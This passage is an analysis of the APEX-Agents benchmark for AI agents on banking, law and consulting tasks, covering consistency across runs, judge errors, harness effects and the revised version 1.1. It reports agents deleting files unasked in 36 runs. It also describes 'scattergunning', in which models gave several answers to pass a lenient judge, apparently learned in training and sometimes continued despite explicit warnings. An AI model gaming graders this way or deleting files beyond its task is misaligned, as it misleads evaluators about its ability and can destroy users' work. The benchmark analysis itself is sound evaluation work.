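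They also do not say whether they calculated the difference within each pair before averaging. If they pooled the runs instead, a task that an agent failed seven times out of eight would add seven runs to the failing side and only one to the other, so the comparison would still partly reflect task difficulty. The comparison also provides little evidence about Kimi K2 Thinking, which failed most tasks all eight times and so supplied only about 70 of the pairs.

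Stronger evidence comes from changing how often agents loop, which Chen and colleagues did by training models to prefer the action that eventually broke a loop over the one that continued it. Before training, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its runs with loops and 68% of those without. Training reduced the share of runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1%, but raised the success rate by only 0.8 points, from 25.1% to 25.9%. If loops had caused the whole difference in failure rates, the success rate should have risen by nearly 9 points.

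The same kind of training helped two larger models more, raising Qwen3-14B from 45.1% to 52.3% and Qwen3-32B from 37.7% to 44.8%. Loops may hurt an agent more when it could otherwise finish the task, while a weaker agent may escape the loop and then fail for another reason. These were synthetic tool-use tasks, not office work, and the training may also have fixed problems other than looping.

Loops seem to be a minor problem for later models. When *Is Bash All You Need?* ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the 480 tasks, exact repeats made up at most 1.7% of tool calls, whichever set of tools the models had. Most failures involved omitted requirements, misapplied rules or wrong numbers.

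### Thirty-six runs with deleted files

No APEX-Agents task asks the agent to delete a file, but agents did so in 36 of the 30,720 runs, or 0.12%. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of these, Grok 4 for six, Gemini 3 Flash for five, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B for two each. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking deleted nothing. (Vidgen and colleagues describe the 21 as files, but the figures for the five models add up to the 36 runs, so they evidently count runs. One run could have deleted several files.)

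GPT-5.2 deleted files in about one run in 180, roughly ten times the rate of the other seven models combined. The number of steps does not explain this, since Kimi K2 Thinking took far more steps. But each agent attempted each task eight times, so the 21 runs in which GPT-5.2 deleted files could come from as few as three tasks. If so, the deletions might be due to something unusual about those tasks rather than a general tendency.

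Vidgen and colleagues write that these deletions can be seen as "rogue" behavior. Whether that is fair depends on details they leave out, including which files the agents deleted. An agent that deletes a temporary copy it made of a spreadsheet is tidying up, but deleting the only signed version of a contract would do serious damage at a real firm with no backup.

It is also unclear how Vidgen and colleagues detected the deletions. Comparing the world before and after a run would reveal missing project files, but not temporary files that the agent created and then deleted. Searching the tool calls for delete commands would find both, though it might miss a deletion inside a longer program. Neither method would count cases where an agent overwrote a good file with a bad one, which can be just as harmful.

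The APEX-Agents paper does not report how many of the 36 runs passed. The rubrics cover only what the task requires, so an agent could delete an unrelated client file, give the right answer and still get full marks.

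## Success on one attempt and failure on the next

In eight runs at each of the 480 tasks, GPT-5.2 solved the most tasks at least once, but Gemini 3 Flash solved the most in all eight runs. The table shows the scores that Vidgen and colleagues report and two shares calculated from them: tasks the model never solved (100% minus Pass@8) and tasks it solved in some runs but not all (Pass@8 minus Pass^8).

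| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 (solved at least once) | Pass^8 (always solved) | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 23.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 29.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | 25.2% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 30.8% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% | 23.3% | 69.0% |
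| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 32.9% | 4.7% | 28.2% | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 10.3% | 88.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0.3% | 14.1% | 85.6% |

Flash solved about 64 tasks on every attempt, solved another 112 on only some attempts, and never solved the other 304. The corresponding numbers are 53, 139 and 288 for GPT-5.2, and 31, 148 and 301 for Gemini 3 Pro.

GPT-5.2's lead on Pass@8 and Flash's lead on Pass^8 could both be due to chance. The 95% intervals for Pass@8 overlap, running from 35.6% to 44.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 32.3% to 41.0% for Flash. Vidgen and colleagues give no intervals for Pass^8, where Flash leads by about 11 tasks.

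(The middle group may be slightly larger than the table suggests. Across the eight models it adds up to about 884 pairs of model and task, while Vidgen and colleagues count 937 pairs with at least one pass and one failure. They don't explain the difference, which averages 1.4 percentage points per model.)

### If every task had the same chance

A Pass@1 of 24% could come from an agent that has a 24% chance of solving each task, or from one that always solves 24% of tasks and never solves the rest. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) criticizes benchmarks that report only single-attempt results, because those results don't distinguish between such agents.

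With the same 24% chance on every task, the probabilities of at least one success and of eight successes would be:

$$1 - 0.76^8 \approx 0.89 \qquad\qquad 0.24^8 \approx 0.00001$$

Flash's results are much closer to the other extreme:

| Share of tasks | Same 24% chance on every task | Flash's results | Always solves 24%, never the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 11% | 63.3% | 76% |
| Sometimes solved | 89% | 23.3% | 0% |
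| Always solved | 0.001% | 13.4% | 24% |

Flash failed 76.0% of its runs, and 83% of those failures were on tasks it never solved. The other 17% were on tasks it solved in another run, compared with 22% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 23% for Gemini 3 Pro. If Flash had matched its best run on every task, its Pass@1 would have been 36.7%.

Vidgen and colleagues conclude that agents can do complex professional work, but often inconsistently. That fits the middle group of tasks, which were solved on only some runs, but not the larger group that no run solved. Foody and colleagues wrote that many failures don't come from a lack of capability, but an agent that misreads the same prompt eight times has a persistent weakness. Some of the unsolved tasks may also have lacked information that any agent would have needed.

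An agent that fails a task eight times may still be able to solve it. If it has a 5% chance on each run, it will fail all eight 66% of the time. With more runs, the agents would have solved a few more tasks, but probably not many. The eighth run raised each model's score by at most one percentage point, and each further run should add less than the one before. Another eight runs would bring GPT-5.2 to about 48% at most.

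Later reruns also found persistent failures. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) ran 452 of the tasks, giving models the original files, searchable text copies, or both. On 188 tasks, at least one model scored zero under all three conditions. That figure overstates the problem for the best model, because a task is included even if only the weakest model failed it. Still, better access to the files did not help the models that failed those tasks.

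Other benchmarks can show the opposite pattern. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 507 customer-service and office-support tasks 20 times each. The open model Qwen3.8-27B passed 51.7% of its runs. It solved 89.4% of tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so about 78% of its failed runs were on tasks it solved in another run. Twenty runs give an agent more chances to succeed at least once and to fail at least once. The agents also had to question a simulated user, whose replies could differ from run to run.

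### Grading errors make agents look less consistent

A task counts toward Pass^8 only if the judge model marks every criterion as met in all eight runs. For a task with four criteria, that requires 32 passing verdicts. In the comparison with experts, the judge wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that an answer had met. If such errors are independent, an agent that answers perfectly every time has about a 54% chance of passing all eight runs ($0.981^{32} \approx 0.54$).

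False passes, by contrast, raise Pass@8. If an agent misses exactly one criterion in every run, the judge's false-pass rate of 1.3% means that at least one of its eight answers has about a 10% chance of passing. Lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions would also raise Pass@8.

Both kinds of error move tasks into the middle group, so the January agents were probably more consistent than the table indicates. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the error rates are rough estimates and a judge that sees the same answer eight times may well give the same verdict each time.

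### How much the models differed

Vidgen and colleagues write that the models' ranking does not change as the number of runs that must all succeed rises from one to eight. Their scores include a small exception. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are nearly tied on Pass@1, with Gemini 3 Pro 0.1 points ahead, but Gemini 3 Pro is 1.2 points behind on Pass^8, having passed 31 tasks in all eight runs to GPT-5's 37.

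The bigger problem is the inference that the agents differ little in consistency, since models can keep the same order and still differ a lot. Of the tasks it solved at least once, Flash solved 37% on every attempt. The figure was 28% for GPT-5.2, 26% for Claude Opus 4.5, 25% for GPT-5, 17% for Gemini 3 Pro and 14% for Grok 4.

The order changes more on Pass@8, where Gemini 3 Pro moves ahead of Flash, Grok 4 ahead of GPT-5, and Kimi K2 Thinking ahead of GPT-OSS-120B.

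Vidgen and colleagues also put Pass@8 about 15 points above Pass@1. That is close to the average gap, which is 14.0 points for all eight models and 15.8 for the six closed ones. But the gap ranges from 6.8 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 18.9 for Gemini 3 Pro. It is 12.7 points for both Flash and GPT-5, 15.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 17.0 for GPT-5.2 and 17.7 for Grok 4.

Partial credit, the share of a task's criteria that an agent met, also varied between runs of the same task. Its standard deviation averaged 0.14 across the eight models. Grok 4 varied the most, at 0.16, and GPT-OSS-120B the least, at 0.09. GPT-OSS-120B's low value doesn't indicate quality, because an agent that scored zero on every run would have a standard deviation of zero.

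### Eight answers and one user

Pass@8 is useful only to someone who can recognize a correct answer. If eight runs of the Kenvue task, with the invented figures used earlier, return the correct 28.00 three times and 27.63 five times, the task counts as solved, but a user who trusts the most common answer will pick the wrong one. A user who picks at random is no more likely to be right than with a single run. To find the right answer, someone has to open the accounts and check which earnings figure belongs in the calculation.

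Programmers can often leave such checks to automated tests, but a valuation or a legal memo usually needs a professional to check it, and the checking adds up quickly. If a banker gives Flash 100 tasks like those in the benchmark, reads one answer to each and always recognizes a correct one, about 24 tasks get done. Asking for new answers to the rest, up to eight per task, finishes about 13 more.

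But to get the extra tasks solved, the banker has to read at least 456 more answers, about 36 for each extra task, because every answer to 63 of the tasks is wrong. At three minutes per answer, checking those 36 answers would take 108 minutes, longer than a professional needs for the average task.

TechInformed concluded in January that agents would be most useful for limited tasks that people can review. That is sensible advice, but reviewing one answer is much more likely to be worth the effort than reviewing eight.

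Pass^8 matters when nobody checks the work, especially if the same job recurs. A firm might test an agent on a monthly valuation, see it succeed and then let it send the results directly to a client. The firm needs to know how likely the next run is to succeed.

The January scores suggest that after one success by Flash, another run of the same task would succeed between 73% and 88% of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the range is 55% to 79%. The exact figure depends on whether the agent solved its inconsistent tasks about half the time, or solved most of them either nearly always or almost never. A success is therefore good evidence that the agent can do the task, but not that it can be left unsupervised.

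An agent with a 69% chance of success on each run would succeed eight times in a row about 5% of the time, so eight straight successes don't guarantee that the next run will succeed. If a user needs a task done only once and won't check the result, Pass@1 is the better guide.

### Four runs on the revised test

In September 2026, Bennett and colleagues reported consistency results for APEX-Agents 1.1, the revised set of 240 tasks, this time with four runs per task. GPT-6 Astra completed 135 tasks (56.3%) in all four runs, the most of any model.

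This is a big improvement on January, but 56.3% and Flash's 13.4% are not directly comparable because the tasks and the judge model changed, and four successes in a row are easier to achieve than eight. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each run succeeds four times in a row 41% of the time and eight times in a row 17% of the time.

The number of runs also matters when comparing benchmarks. On the coding test *SWE Atlas* (2026), models typically solved two to three times as many tasks in at least one of three runs as in all three. With eight runs, that ratio would be higher.

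GPT-6 Astra's successes also clustered in certain tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest Pass@1 at the time, 68.6%. An agent with a 68.6% chance of success on every task would complete only about 22% of tasks in all four runs.

Bennett and colleagues add that GPT-6 Astra solved fewer tasks at least once than other models with a similar Pass@1. It was more consistent, so a similar number of successful runs covered fewer different tasks. One of the less consistent models might be the better choice for a user who checks every answer and is willing to retry.

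Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher Pass@1 than GPT-6 Astra but could not have solved more than 56.3% of the tasks in all four runs. Its other successes must have come from tasks that it solved in at most three runs, so it solved at least 16% of the tasks, or about 40, in some runs and failed them in others.

According to Bennett and colleagues, the gap between solving a task once and solving it every time is wider on the revised test than on the original. An agent sometimes found the relevant instructions among jumbled messages, but in other runs of the same task it never looked for them.

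A habit like that can produce a very wide gap. If an agent checked the messages in 60% of its runs and succeeded in exactly those runs, it would solve 97% of such tasks at least once in four runs, but only 13% of them all four times.

The higher scores may also have widened the gap. An agent that fails or passes nearly every task cannot vary much from one attempt to the next, and the revision moved many models from low scores toward the middle of the scale.

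Mercor now runs each APEX-Agents task three times and combines the results into a single Pass@1 score, according to its *Benchmarking methodology*. Gemini 4 Carbon's 84.2% on the leaderboard could therefore mean that it completes anywhere from 53% to 84% of the tasks in all three runs.

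## Later models that gave several answers or did not check the messages

By June 2026, the best Pass@1 on the original 480 tasks had doubled, from 24.0% in January to 49.6%. Mercor then discovered that some models were earning points by giving several answers to questions that had only one. About six weeks after the June result, it announced a new leader with only 43.5%.

| Date in 2026 | Version of the test | Leader announced by Mercor | Pass@1 |
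|---|---|---|---|
| January | Original | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% |
| February | Original | Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.8% |
| June | Original | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% |
| July | Original | Claude Opus 5 | 43.5% |
| September | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |
| October | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% |
| November | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 45% with several attempts at each task, according to *Maybe AI agents can be lawyers after all*. Gemini 3.5 Flash later scored 49.6% with a single attempt, according to Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards*. Gemini 3.5 Flash still led on June 9, when Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 45.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 42.5% and GPT-5.5 at 38.4%, each plus or minus about four points.

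The newer models got these scores without longer runs. Fable 5 averaged 22.6 steps, less than half as many as January's winner. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol earned 49.8 points per million tokens and used 757,000 tokens per run. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore scored about 38%, matching GPT-5.5 with roughly half the tokens.

The next leader was Claude Opus 5, which scored 43.5% according to Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. Two models had scored higher in June, but Bennett and colleagues later explained that Mercor had removed or withheld the scores of models that gave multiple answers.

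They did not name the models, but Gemini 3.5 Flash was probably one of them. In June it scored 57.0% Pass@1 in banking. After GPT-6 Astra came out, Mercor published a later leaderboard for the original test, where the best banking score was 55.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash would have been first if its score had still counted, whether the leaderboard used Pass@1 or the mean score, which can't be lower than Pass@1.

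Fable 5, which was still on that later leaderboard, is a less clear case because Anthropic had re-released it in the meantime. The new release scored about 11 points lower on Mercor's coding benchmark, according to Mercor's *Model releases*, so its APEX-Agents score may have dropped for reasons unrelated to hedging.

### Two figures for one criterion

In early July, Mercor discovered a problem it named scattergunning, in which an agent gives several answers even though the files determine only one.

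Suppose an agent must value a company by comparing it with five similar ones. Investors value those five at 7, 8, 9, 10 and 16 times their yearly EBITDA, and the company's own EBITDA is $50 million. The median multiple of 9 gives a value of $450 million, while the mean of 10 gives $500 million. In a chat thread, a senior banker has told the team to use the median, because one unusual company can distort the mean. The rubric's only criterion is that the answer states a value of $450 million.

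| Agent's answer | Judge that looks only for the correct figure | Judge in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $450 million | Met | Met |
| $500 million | Not met | Not met |
| $450 million with the median, or $500 million with the mean | Met | Not met |

The third agent may never have opened the chat. It still passes under the first judge, because its answer contains the correct figure and the criterion does not rule out a second figure.

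The advantage grows with the number of criteria. If an agent has two equally likely answers for each of four independent criteria, it has only about a 6% chance of guessing all four correctly ($0.5^4 \approx 0.06$), but it passes if it gives both answers each time. Scattergunning helps only when the agent has thought of the correct answer. An agent that took its EBITDA from the wrong company's accounts would list two wrong values.

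Bennett and colleagues do not explain where the habit came from. Training is a plausible source, since companies train models on tasks with similar rubrics. If a rubric rewards any answer that contains the correct figure, answers with two figures score higher on average, and training reinforces them. This could happen even if the models did not recognize that they were exploiting the grading.

### When hedging is reasonable

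Without the banker's message, giving both values and explaining the difference would be more honest than guessing which one was wanted. The prompt does not specify the median or the mean, and the agent is not allowed to ask.

Bennett and colleagues accept that hedging is arguably correct in such cases. But they think it is often a poor choice in professional work, where a banker would usually choose either the median or the mean for a buyout model rather than submit a version for each. Their stronger argument is that the problem no longer arises on the revised test, because each task now has one correct answer that an agent can find.

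The first reply is only partly convincing. A good analyst does choose a method, but also tells the client which one the number depends on, especially if the other would change the result by $50 million. The second reply works if the revised tasks are complete. It can't justify removing every earlier score, because some of the original tasks lacked details and a model may have been right to hedge on those.

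Hedging is also hard to judge from the answer alone, because an agent that read every message and found no instruction may write the same sentence as one that never looked. Only the steps of the run distinguish them, and the judge model for the original test did not receive those steps.

### What changed in APEX-Agents 1.1

Mercor released the revised test on September 8, 2026. Its experts audited the tasks three times. In the first two audits, they checked that each task had a single correct answer and enough information to determine it. In the third, they checked that the information they had added to the files was fair. They kept 80 tasks per profession, half the original number.

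According to Mercor, the dataset has 31 worlds with 5,182 files and no longer includes two of the ten banking worlds. The rubrics average 3.98 criteria, close to the earlier 4.06.

Mercor placed many of the missing details in mail, spreadsheets and other documents. Putting them all in the prompt would have made the tasks less like office work, where a manager seldom spells out every convention. In the invented valuation task, the prompt would still be only "value the company", and the instruction to use the median would be in a message from weeks earlier.

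This makes the tasks fairer but adds a step. A thorough agent no longer has to guess, but an agent that would have guessed correctly before may now miss the message and guess wrong. Bennett and colleagues report that scores went up overall.

Agents also get more guidance than in January. The system prompt now includes a note that useful context may be in the world's files, including messages, along with a definition of scattergunning and a warning that a scattergunned answer will receive no credit. An agent that hedges on version 1.1 has therefore ignored an explicit instruction, unlike the models that hedged earlier in the year.

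### The new judge and its mistakes

The new judge model is DeepSeek V4 Flash, the most accurate of the models that Mercor considered. Mercor improved the judge's instructions with Genetic-Pareto optimization (GEPA), which repeatedly rewrites a prompt, tests the versions and builds on the best ones. For this, Mercor's researchers used 1,407 criteria from 337 runs that they had labeled by hand, holding back 354 to test the result.

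When a response gives several answers for one criterion, the judge gives zero only for that criterion. A legal memo that does this on one of five criteria can still earn 80% toward the mean score, but it counts as a failure under Pass@1.

This judge catches far more scattergunning than one without the special instructions, but it also rejects more good answers. Its false-fail rate, the share of criteria it marks as not met when the answer meets them, was 8.0%, compared with 5.3% for the simpler judge. With at most 354 criteria, that difference is no more than about ten extra mistakes, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

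Even so, an 8.0% error rate seems high for a test with all-or-nothing grading. If the errors were independent, a flawless answer to a four-criterion task would pass only 72% of the time ($0.92^4 \approx 0.72$), down from 80% with the simpler judge. With the rubric lengths in version 1.1, a perfect agent would score between 72% and 77% on the whole test.

Gemini 4 Carbon scored 84.2%, so the judge can't be making independent mistakes at that rate on the leading models' answers. The labeled sample may have contained more hedged and borderline answers, which are harder to grade. The mistakes may also be concentrated in a few answers, where one misjudgment leads to several wrong fails. Either way, the penalty for the best models must be smaller than the 8.0% suggests, though it could be substantial for models that often add notes and alternatives.

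Some readers would call the answer "$450 million, using the median (the mean would give $500 million)" a commitment with a helpful note, and others would call it a hedge. Bennett and colleagues say the line between the two is often subtle, and people who graded the same material disagreed about it. They defend the new judge partly because it was more accurate than the average of three independent human graders. That is reassuring, but some penalties still depend on a distinction that people can't draw reliably.

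The new grading reduced some older models' Pass@1 by "over 20%" compared with the simpler judge, despite the warning in the system prompt. Bennett and colleagues do not specify whether they mean percentage points or a share of the score. A model that scored 50% under the simpler judge would drop below 30% in the first case and below 40% in the second.

Newer leading models generally received no penalty, and a few received a small one. This is some evidence that the large penalties came from models giving several answers and not from the judge's extra mistakes, which should have hurt the newer models as well. But a few newer models ended up behind older ones that did not give several answers, so the practice had not disappeared entirely.

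### Agents that never searched the messages

Once the missing details were in the files, some agents showed a second weakness by rarely looking for them. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs, and Claude models did so slightly less often than Google's. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched them in only about 15% of theirs, even though the system prompt mentioned the messages.

Models scored much higher when they searched. Bennett and colleagues report a "task-level uplift" on Pass@1 of 24.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 29.7%, the largest of any model, for Kimi K3. They believe that not searching lowered the scores of Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

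They must be right to some extent, because Mercor deliberately put information that agents need in the messages. Without the median rule, an agent can only guess or hedge. But the uplift figures probably overstate the effect.

The term "task-level" suggests a comparison between runs of the same task, some with a search and some without. That would prevent easy tasks from distorting the result, but the runs could still differ in other ways. An agent that begins by listing the folders and planning its work may be more likely both to search the messages and to check its arithmetic. In the invented example below, one agent attempts the same task 100 times, and searching has no effect.

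| Type of run | Searched the messages | Of these, passed | Did not search | Of these, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 28 (70%) | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Hurried | 10 | 3 (30%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| All | 50 | 31 (62%) | 50 | 19 (38%) |

A search makes no difference to the pass rate among careful runs or among hurried ones. Runs with a search have a pass rate 24 percentage points higher overall, but only because most of them are careful.

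Kimi K3's uplift also may not apply to the runs in which it did not search. If the 29.7% means percentage points and a search would have helped equally in the other 85% of runs, its overall score would rise by about 25 points. But Kimi K3 may have searched mainly when something in a file pointed to a message, which is when a search is most likely to help. In other tasks, the missing detail may be in a spreadsheet, or the prompt may already be clear.

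Mercor could measure the effect properly by giving Kimi K3 the relevant message at the start of every run and comparing the results with its usual ones. It could also choose half of the runs at random and instruct the model to search in those.

Bennett and colleagues report that Gemini models searched most often, but Claude models were generally better at using what they found. For example, an agent can read the banker's message about the median and still apply the median to the wrong set of companies.

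### The leaderboard in November 2026

In November, Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* listed Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the top three. The table adds some earlier scores on the same version, mostly from Mercor's *APEX newsletter*, so it is not a complete ranking.

| Model | Pass@1 on version 1.1 | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% | 79.9–88.5% |
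| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 78.1–86.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 80.1% | 75.4–84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% | 70.8–80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% | 68.6–78.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 63.7–73.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.8% | 62.7–72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% | 60.7–70.9% |

Gemini 4 Neon, the newest Google model and the leader in consulting, is missing from the top three. It either scored below 80.1% overall or did not yet have an overall score.

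The order of the top three is uncertain. Carbon leads Fable 5.2 by 4.1 points, or about ten tasks. If that lead came from 25 tasks that only Carbon passed and 15 that only Fable 5.2 passed, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time between two equally good models. The test now has 240 tasks instead of 480, which makes it worse at separating models of similar ability, and several models now have similar scores.

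### Why 24% and 84% are not on one scale

Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0% on APEX-Agents and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 84.2%. Both figures are Pass@1, but most of what goes into that score changed between the two results.

| | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 480 | 240, partly with added information |
| Judge model | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Several answers to one criterion | Could pass | Earn zero |
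| Advice to search the messages | No | Yes |
| Harness | ReAct with a toolbelt | A newer loop with shortened tool output |
| Step limit | 250 | 100 |
| Runs per task | 8 | 3 |
| Reasoning setting | High | Maximum |

Clearer tasks and more reasoning should raise scores, while the stricter judge and the lower step limit should reduce them. The number of runs affects how precise Pass@1 is but should not change it on average. The published dataset's default limit is 250 steps, but Mercor specifies 100 for the leaderboard runs. The default settings also run Claude models without extended thinking, which makes the results harder to compare.

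A few models have scores on both versions. Mercor reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 43.5% on the original test and 65.8% on version 1.1, a rise of 22.3 points. Given the random error in both scores, the true difference could be from about 16 to 29 points. GPT-6 Astra's law score rose by a similar amount, from 67.9% to 88.9%, assuming both are mean scores.

GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, scored 4.7% in January and averages 4.4% across the three professions on version 1.1. The revised test is evidently much easier for a strong agent, which can find and use the added details, but not for a weak one. Readers therefore can't use a single number to convert old scores into new ones.

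Opus 5 can still serve as a rough link between the two versions. The gap between 24.0% and 84.2% is 60.2 points, and it divides into three parts:

$$\underbrace{43.5 - 24.0}_{\text{better models, original test}} + \underbrace{65.8 - 43.5}_{\text{same model, new version}} + \underbrace{84.2 - 65.8}_{\text{better models, version 1.1}} = 19.5 + 22.3 + 18.4$$

By this estimate, a little over a third of the apparent rise comes from the change of test. The rest comes from better models and is a large improvement for ten months. Using another model as the link would give a different split, and a one-point gain near the top of the scale may not represent the same progress as one near the bottom.

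Scores on the original tasks have also kept rising. Qwen4 Max scored 59.1% in Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, which uses a different harness. To compare directly with the January results, Mercor would need to run either Gemini 3 Flash on version 1.1 or Gemini 4 Carbon on the original 480 tasks with the original harness and a judge that rejects scattergunning.

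## What outside reruns and reviews found

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reviewed the APEX-Agents tasks for the research group Epoch AI. Artificial Analysis later ran most of the tasks in its own harness, and researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University ran all 480 with five sets of tools.

### Messy files, isolated tasks

Brand and Burnham compared APEX-Agents with two other tests of economically valuable work. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers completed for real clients, and OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations.

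| | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts, who made them hard for models | Real freelance projects | Experts |
| Files provided | Many more than the task needs | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Average human time | 2 hours | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Grading | Judge model with a rubric | Experts compare the output with a human's | Experts compare the output with a human's |
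| Top score, February 2026 | 30% | 4% | 74% |

They thought the clutter in the APEX-Agents worlds probably makes the tasks more realistic, though they could not say how closely it resembles a real firm's. They also thought it reasonable to use a judge model for rubrics made up of fairly objective facts. They could not find out how Mercor paid the task writers, which matters because poorly paid experts might leave out the details that make a task realistic.

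Their main reservation is about what the tasks leave out. An agent gets one fixed prompt and hands in one set of outputs. In *Can AI Agents Replace White-Collar Workers?*, Quinn quotes a law prompt that shows how this differs from office work. The user wants a comparison of two supply contract templates for Acme, a steel supplier hurt by tariffs, and advice on lending Acme money secured on what its customers owe it. At a law firm, an associate would probably ask how much risk the client will accept, and the client might change the plan after reading the first draft. The agent also doesn't have to consider the client's wider strategy or policies.

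Brand and Burnham think even very high scores would not imply full automation. They expect a change like the one programmers have seen, in which people hand over more of the execution and spend more time planning, delegating and checking. That seems right, since a test of isolated tasks can't measure whether an agent would notice that the client has asked for the wrong thing. But being unable to ask the client questions can also make a task harder, so a low score may understate how useful an agent would be to someone who answers them.

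Brand and Burnham also suspected that Mercor's harness held the models back. Many of its tools (they counted 79, while the January paper lists 63) are wrappers around Python packages such as python-docx, which edits Word files. Models probably know the packages well, but they have to learn the wrappers' syntax during the run and manage the toolbelt. They expected a harness based only on code to do better.

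### The same tasks in another harness

Artificial Analysis excluded two banking worlds that depend on outside services, which left 452 tasks. It ran each task three times in its own harness, Stirrup, and averaged the pass rates. Stirrup keeps the toolbelt but stops a run after 200 turns. When a tool returns too much text, Stirrup cuts all but the first 20,000 and last 5,000 characters, so an agent may miss a figure in the middle of a long file.

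Artificial Analysis ranks Qwen4 Max first with 59.1%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 47.1% and Qwen3.8 Max with 42.4%. It has apparently not run the newest models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which would almost certainly be in the top three. GPT-OSS-120B is the only one of the eight January models among the headline figures, and it appears there for its low cost of $0.20 per task.

Gemini 3.5 Flash is therefore the best comparison with Mercor's own results. It scored 49.6% on Mercor's leaderboard in June, and the outside rerun differed by only 2.5 points despite using a different harness. The missing banking tasks, where the model was strongest, account for about half a point of that gap.

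This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both scores used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. That judge gave credit for hedged answers, which probably raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score. In June, Gemini 3.5 Flash must have averaged about 46% across law and consulting. On the revised test, it completed only 19.7% of the consulting tasks, according to Mercor. Hedging may not explain the whole drop, since the model could also have missed the details Mercor added to the files. But a rerun with the same judge repeats the judge's mistakes, so the 59.1% for Qwen4 Max could also be too high.

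### A command line against application tools

*Is Bash All You Need?* tested Brand and Burnham's suspicion more directly. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same tasks and basic prompt but varied the tools. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent met every criterion.

| Tools | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Cost per task, Opus 4.8 | Cost per task, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 application tools | 24.2% | 23.3% | $0.73 | $0.52 |
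| Application tools and a Unix shell | 29.8% | 29.6% | $0.60 | $0.42 |
| Shell only | 30.0% | 28.3% | $0.48 | $0.40 |
| Shell, plus a folder for tools the agent writes and reuses | 28.3% | 29.2% | $0.50 | $0.44 |
| Programs that can call only the application tools | 22.3% | 20.6% | $0.61 | $0.48 |

The median number of tool calls per task fell from 13 with application tools to 7.5 with the shell, and the agents used a little over half as many tokens. An agent with application tools might have to open or search forty contracts one at a time to find one clause, while an agent with a shell can write a short program that searches them all and prints the matching lines.

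The shell raised the mean score by 6.2 points, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 8.7. Of the 960 pairs of model and task, 596 scored the same with and without the shell, 220 scored higher with it and 144 scored lower.

The agents in the last row of the table could also combine many steps in one program, but only by calling the application tools, and they did no better than agents that called the tools one by one. The shell's advantage therefore seems to come from access to ordinary code, as Brand and Burnham had suggested, and not from combining steps.

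Adding six points to the January scores would be a mistake, because Mercor's harness already let agents run code alongside the application tools. Vidgen and colleagues report that running code was the most common tool call, with about 256,000 uses. The January setup was therefore closest to the second row. Removing the application tools from agents that had a shell changed the mean score by only 0.2 points, and the interval makes a gain of more than about 2.4 points unlikely. The comparison does not measure how much the toolbelt lowered the January models' scores, because it involved 20 application tools instead of 63.

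(Microsoft has a commercial stake in this question. Its Copilot Studio product uses a shell-based harness, and the researchers thank the Copilot Studio team for feedback.)

### What belongs to the model and what to the harness

Mercor tested the same two models on the same 480 tasks in June 2026, and the results show how much a score can change with the setup.

| Setup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8's lead |
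|---|---|---|---|
| Application tools only | 24.2% | 23.3% | 0.9 points |
| Shell only | 30.0% | 28.3% | 1.7 points |
| Mercor's leaderboard, June 2026 | 42.5% | 38.4% | 4.1 points |

Opus 4.8 scored from 24% to 42%, a spread much larger than its lead over GPT-5.5 in any row. Tools account for only about six points of that spread. The researchers left the reasoning effort at each company's default, while Mercor's leaderboard uses the maximum, and they warn that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. More reasoning probably explains much of the remaining gap, but the harness, the prompt and possibly the judge model also differed.

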